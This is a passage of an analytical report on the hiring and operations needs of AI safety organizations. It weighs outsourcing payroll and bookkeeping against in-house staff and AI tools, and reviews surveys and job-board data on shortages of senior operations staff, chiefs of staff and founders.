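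A group can roughly judge when to hire by how much work it has. If a provider charges $90 an hour, Parallax's $60,000 salary would buy 667 hours of its time, and the bottom of Forethought's Bay Area range would buy about 1,300. An employee becomes cheaper somewhere between these figures, or a little above them counting benefits, which is between a third and two-thirds of a full-time job. A group should probably hire sooner if the founder is answering the provider's questions every day, because the work then depends on knowledge the provider doesn't have.

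Hiring is slow, though. Forethought offered to move faster on applications that arrived by 9 July, stopped accepting them on 16 August and planned to make offers in early October. Senior roles can take longer because AI safety organizations often struggle to fill them, according to the career guide *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. A group that receives a grant in July can't wait until autumn to run payroll, so even founders who intend to hire may need a provider for the first few months.

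### Doing it yourself with AI

AI tools reduce the hours needed to handle administration in-house, which makes a provider worse value at the same fee. If our researchers could use AI to cut their 500 hours to 250, and a $20,000 provider still left them with 100, they would pay $133 for each hour saved. Providers can use the same tools, as Impact Ops does, so their fees should fall too.

In 2026 Anthropic launched a plugin that connects its AI model Claude to accounting and payment software, with ready-made procedures for payroll, invoicing and closing the monthly accounts. A person has to approve each action. This suits a founder who can recognize a wrong entry, but the approval step is no safeguard if the founder can't.

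Raise, a British network of student groups that promotes effective giving, had more than ten local accounts to manage and found almost no suitable software except a package for churches. One of its staff built a tool with Claude in a few days, and the groups now have little need for their own treasurers. That staff member still advises outsourcing well-defined, repeatable tasks, such as part-time bookkeeping. Building a tool makes more sense when an organization has someone who can maintain it and a problem that is unusual, which a new research group's payroll seldom is.

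High Impact Professionals, a nonprofit that helps people move into more useful careers, also automated much of its administration. In *Claudifying program operations at HIP* (2026), it credits this to a list of about 350 tasks involved in running one round of its training programme, and advises organizations without such a list to start by writing one. New founders will find this difficult because they haven't yet done most of the tasks, while a provider that has set up a dozen organizations already knows what belongs on the list. AI may therefore help a group more with taking over its own administration in its second or third year than with managing without a provider in its first.

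## Whether AI safety is short of operations people

An organization that outsources its payroll and bookkeeping will still want to hire someone to run operations as it grows. People in effective altruism and AI safety have disagreed since 2018 about how scarce operations staff are.

### The argument from 2018 to 2022

80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations* (first published in March 2018) said that many leaders saw a shortage of skilled operations staff. Its main evidence was a 2017 survey of people running effective altruism organizations. These leaders named operations as a need at their own organizations 10 times, compared with 15 times for management and 20 for generalist researchers, though much of what they called management probably overlapped with operations.

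The article also cited one manager who valued a good junior operations employee at $300,000 in donations and a senior one at $5 million. These were rough guesses, and they don't fit well with how employers behaved. An organization that expected $5 million of value from a hire could offer a much higher salary before giving up on the search, and 80,000 Hours itself thought that operations staff should earn more.

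By 2020 the charity had softened its view. It added a note that several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer jobs were open, and organizations seemed to find it easier to hire from outside the community.

In January 2022 an anonymous policy worker asked on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, whether the shortage was worse than ever. Someone who had spent two years in operations at CHAI, an AI research centre in Berkeley, replied by rating the need for each type of role from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that a group would pay a $20,000 bonus to get the person. Junior project managers scored 5, project managers and chief operating officers 7, people managers 8, and chiefs of staff 9.

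Another respondent, who had hired operations staff for two organizations, had never noticed a shortage. Their hiring rounds regularly drew more than 100 applicants, of whom about ten were highly skilled, up from two or three in 2018. Both organizations were fully remote. The respondent suspected that the groups struggling to hire wanted people to work in San Francisco or London for salaries lower than those of technical jobs there.

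A member of Open Philanthropy's hiring staff said that over the previous year they had received more requests for referrals for operations jobs than for any other kind, and that they could easily think of ten or more organizations that were struggling to hire. After reading this, the respondent with 100 applicants conceded that the unmet demand was probably higher than they had thought. They still found good junior staff easy to hire, and suggested that the shortage was of executives and founders. CHAI's ratings are consistent with this, so the three agreed more than they first seemed to.

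A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks, objected in 2019 to treating "operations" as a single skill. The manager argued that people used the word for abilities that barely overlap, and often for demanding jobs with little autonomy and comparatively low pay. Someone who can run a conference for 500 people may be useless at closing the monthly accounts, which is a good reason to distrust any survey that offers "operations" as one answer.

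A manager with nine years' experience made the same complaint about autonomy in 2022. Several organizations had encouraged the writer to apply for senior operations jobs, but some advertisements gave more than half of the job to implementing processes, and others presented it as freeing the existing leaders to do the strategic work. One hiring manager more or less said that someone without a technical background would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions. Employers were also wary of people who had never worked at an effective altruism organization. The writer passed over many of the jobs for these reasons and assumed that other good candidates did too.

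Some readers thought hiring a senior outsider was riskier than the writer suggested. But if the writer's experience is common, the shortage is partly of jobs that a good manager would want, and training more candidates won't fix that.

### What employers report now

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 people running AI safety organizations about their hiring. Four kinds of people were especially hard to find: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the field. Only the first is an operations role. The published summary is a short newsletter without counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 38 mentioned chiefs of staff.

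The charity's 2026 career review, *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, makes a broader claim. It cites two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by an unnamed grantmaker, in which organizations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, including chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme and people managers. The 80,000 Hours survey is probably the one from 2025, whose summary mentions only chiefs of staff. The grantmaker's survey may support the other roles, but it is hard to give it much weight without a sample size or questionnaire.

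Numbers of applicants are more informative, and the best come from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, an April 2026 post by Topaz, agucova and Bates. They drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. A vacancy can therefore attract many applicants but few good ones, which would explain how the employer with 100 applicants and the employers who couldn't hire were both right in 2022.

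Topaz and colleagues blame the field's training programmes. By their count, about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for everyone else will train 300. They also estimate that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so training is split in roughly the same proportion as existing jobs. The imbalance is a problem only if the field needs a larger share of non-researchers than it has now, as they believe it does. They were also announcing a new residency for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

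Two people who were trying to move into such jobs looked for evidence from employers. They contacted about 20 organizations and based their 2026 study on seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most of the organizations worked on governance or field-building, and few if any did technical research. The study counted operations, organization-building and research management as generalist work.

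Nearly everyone interviewed hired mainly through personal connections. Open hiring rounds tended to bring in few applicants, or people who didn't know the field. One person who matched candidates with employers said that about half of the roles they filled in a year were close to operations. But the leader of a small, established research group said hiring for operations wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had just filled its vacancy. Referrals can solve the problem for a group that has a network, but new founders with few contacts and experienced managers whom nobody in the field knows are much worse off.

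The largest analysis covers 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Each vacancy had one or more skill labels. 43% were labelled research, 19% operations and 14% management. The operations figure is too high because the label also covered strategy until mid-2024. The analyst's rough correction lowers it to 15%.

The analyst separately examined 349 leadership jobs, identified by titles such as "chief", "head" and "director". Management was among the main requirements for 52% of these, operations for 36% and research for 9%. But only 124 of the 702 operations vacancies were leadership jobs, so most of the demand was for less senior staff.

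These counts measure demand but can't show a shortage. A job filled in a week counts the same as one that stays open for a year, and senior jobs filled privately don't appear.

MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, reached a different conclusion. In the last quarter of 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. It found that the main constraint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organizations hire only those who need little supervision, and many promising junior researchers can't get hired.

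Understandably, research leads mostly talk about researchers, and people who run generalist programmes mostly hear about generalists. But MATS Research also found growing demand for what it calls "Amplifiers", who facilitate research and manage projects across organizations. Topaz and colleagues would count many of these people as generalists. In both accounts, employers are short of experienced people.

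A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, by the person who analysed the job board, also lists operations jobs among the hardest to fill, especially at senior level. It adds five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals but otherwise rests largely on the earlier posts, so it shouldn't count as another independent finding. The reviewer warned that a few people and organizations had produced most of the material.

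The evidence for a shortage of senior operations people is fairly consistent but thin. Nobody has published how long these vacancies stay open or what salaries employers offered before they gave up on filling them, which would be better evidence than leaders' reports of what they find difficult.

### How much a newcomer has to know

Many people have run operations for a growing company or charity, but AI safety is short of them because employers also want candidates who know the field. Employers disagree about how long it takes to learn.

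*Scaling organisations making AI go well* takes a stricter view of how well operations leaders must know the field. A chief operating officer helps decide what the organization should do, and a team that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary charity. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organization's leaders on such questions. Some organizations promote junior staff who know the field rather than hire managers who don't.

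Several people in the interview study thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas good judgment about running an organization takes years to develop. One group had hired someone with no AI safety experience for a senior job working with outside institutions, and was delighted with the result. Another interviewee with a lot of hiring experience said the best sign in an operations candidate was previous work at a nonprofit. A reader who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted that anyone could learn the field in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. The reader thought people who take up a summary of the field's competing worldviews tend to think they understand them when they don't.

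Both sides may be right about different jobs. 80,000 Hours argued in its older article that outsiders do best where the steps are clear and a manager can easily check the work, and worst where the job depends on judgment. A finance manager can probably learn enough in a month, but a chief of staff who answers the director's email and sits in on most decisions will need longer. An employer who applies the chief of staff's standard to every operations job will turn away people who could have done the work.

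### Whether the field also lacks founders

In a 2025 essay, a leader of MATS argued that AI safety also undervalues founders and the people who build up the field. Researchers get more status, often better pay, and easier access to the offices where funders spend time, so people who could start organizations do research instead. The writer, who disclosed a personal stake as a founder, added that people who worry about catastrophic risks tend to be cautious, which is a drawback in a founder.

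The essay uses MATS's own figures, which showed applications from would-be mentors growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows growing 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. At that rate the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, but the writer wanted it to grow at least tenfold. More founders would create more places for the applicants to work.

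The writer answers three objections. The first is that the field lacks good ideas for more organizations to pursue. The writer replies that several research agendas could already absorb more people, and that prizes and incubators could produce others. The second is that fast growth would lower the quality of the work. The writer answers that funders and selective programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply. The third is that great founders might succeed without help. The writer responds that the startup incubator Y Combinator has still produced some great companies, and that contacts made at a workshop helped MATS grow.

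The reply on quality is the least convincing, because it relies on experienced people to do the selecting, and the field is short of them. The growth figures also don't show that a lack of founders is the constraint. A lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers would produce the same gap, and the spring 2026 review found no solid evidence of too few founders. If the essay persuaded more people to start organizations, demand for entity setup and bookkeeping would rise at once, and demand for chief operating officers would rise a year or two later.

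### What outsourcing can relieve

Most of what a provider sells is work that the field can already get done. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, even small organizations almost always delegate payroll and taxes to staff or outside consultants. The job board's count of only 43 finance vacancies in three years also supports this. 80,000 Hours had seen several organizations struggle to find a good bookkeeper, and a provider solves that problem directly. But a provider can't fill most of the roles that employers describe as scarce.

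| Work | Hard to hire for? | What an outside firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, payroll, tax | Seldom | Nearly all of it |
| Recruitment | Yes, if the recruiter has to know the field | Find and test candidates, but not make the final choice |
| Programme and research management | Yes | Some of the logistics |
| Chief operating officer, director of operations | Yes | Advise, or cover the role part-time at a small group |
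| Chief of staff | Yes, perhaps the hardest | Very little, because the job depends on knowing one leader well |

Outsourcing can still help indirectly by saving the field's current senior people time. If 50 heads of operations each spent one day a week on back-office work and handed all of it to a firm, the field would gain as much senior time as if it had hired ten more. The real gain is probably smaller, because most of them have already delegated this work.

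Outsourcing could also make senior operations jobs more attractive. The manager who complained in 2022 didn't want a job that was mostly implementing processes. A group that has already outsourced its payroll and filings can advertise a job with more management and strategy. This only works if the group's leaders are willing to share decisions, and a provider can't make them willing.

Outsourcing recruitment addresses the shortage more directly, and Impact Ops has already searched for operations staff for some of its clients. Founders like our two Berkeley researchers, who may know many scientists but no chief operating officers, can use a recruiter's contacts in place of the personal networks that established groups rely on. A recruiter can also tell a client that its job description will put good people off. If a search ends with two strong candidates, the recruiter can recommend the runner-up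 to another client.

Better recruitment can add only so much to the field. If ten groups are looking for a director of operations and only six suitable people exist, it may fill six of the jobs faster, but four groups will still go without. Hiring someone from another AI safety group just moves the vacancy. The number of operations people in the field rises only when the recruiter brings in someone from outside, and the client must be willing to hire someone who is still learning the field.

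Even a specialist has difficulty finding those people. 80,000 Hours, which runs searches for other organizations, said in an August 2026 job advertisement that roughly half of the people who got the jobs it was recruiting for had never been in its candidate database. It called the breadth and quality of this data the biggest constraint on its headhunting team. The figure measures only the database's coverage, since headhunters also approach people who aren't on their lists, but it suggests that a recruiter who mainly searches existing contacts will miss many of the best candidates.

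Part-time contracts may be a better way for outsiders to enter the field. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that contract and consulting work was an underused, low-risk way for an employer and an applicant to try each other out. An experienced manager could spend a few months helping a group with its budget or hiring, learn how people in the field think, and then apply for a permanent job with a reference that other employers will trust. A provider with dozens of AI safety clients is well placed to offer people such work, although its clients may then hire them away.

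Recruiters who know AI safety are scarce too. The career review lists recruiting leads among the roles that organizations struggle to fill, and Impact Ops has advertised for one twice. An outsourcing firm hires from the same small pool as its clients, but each recruiter it hires can work for many groups.
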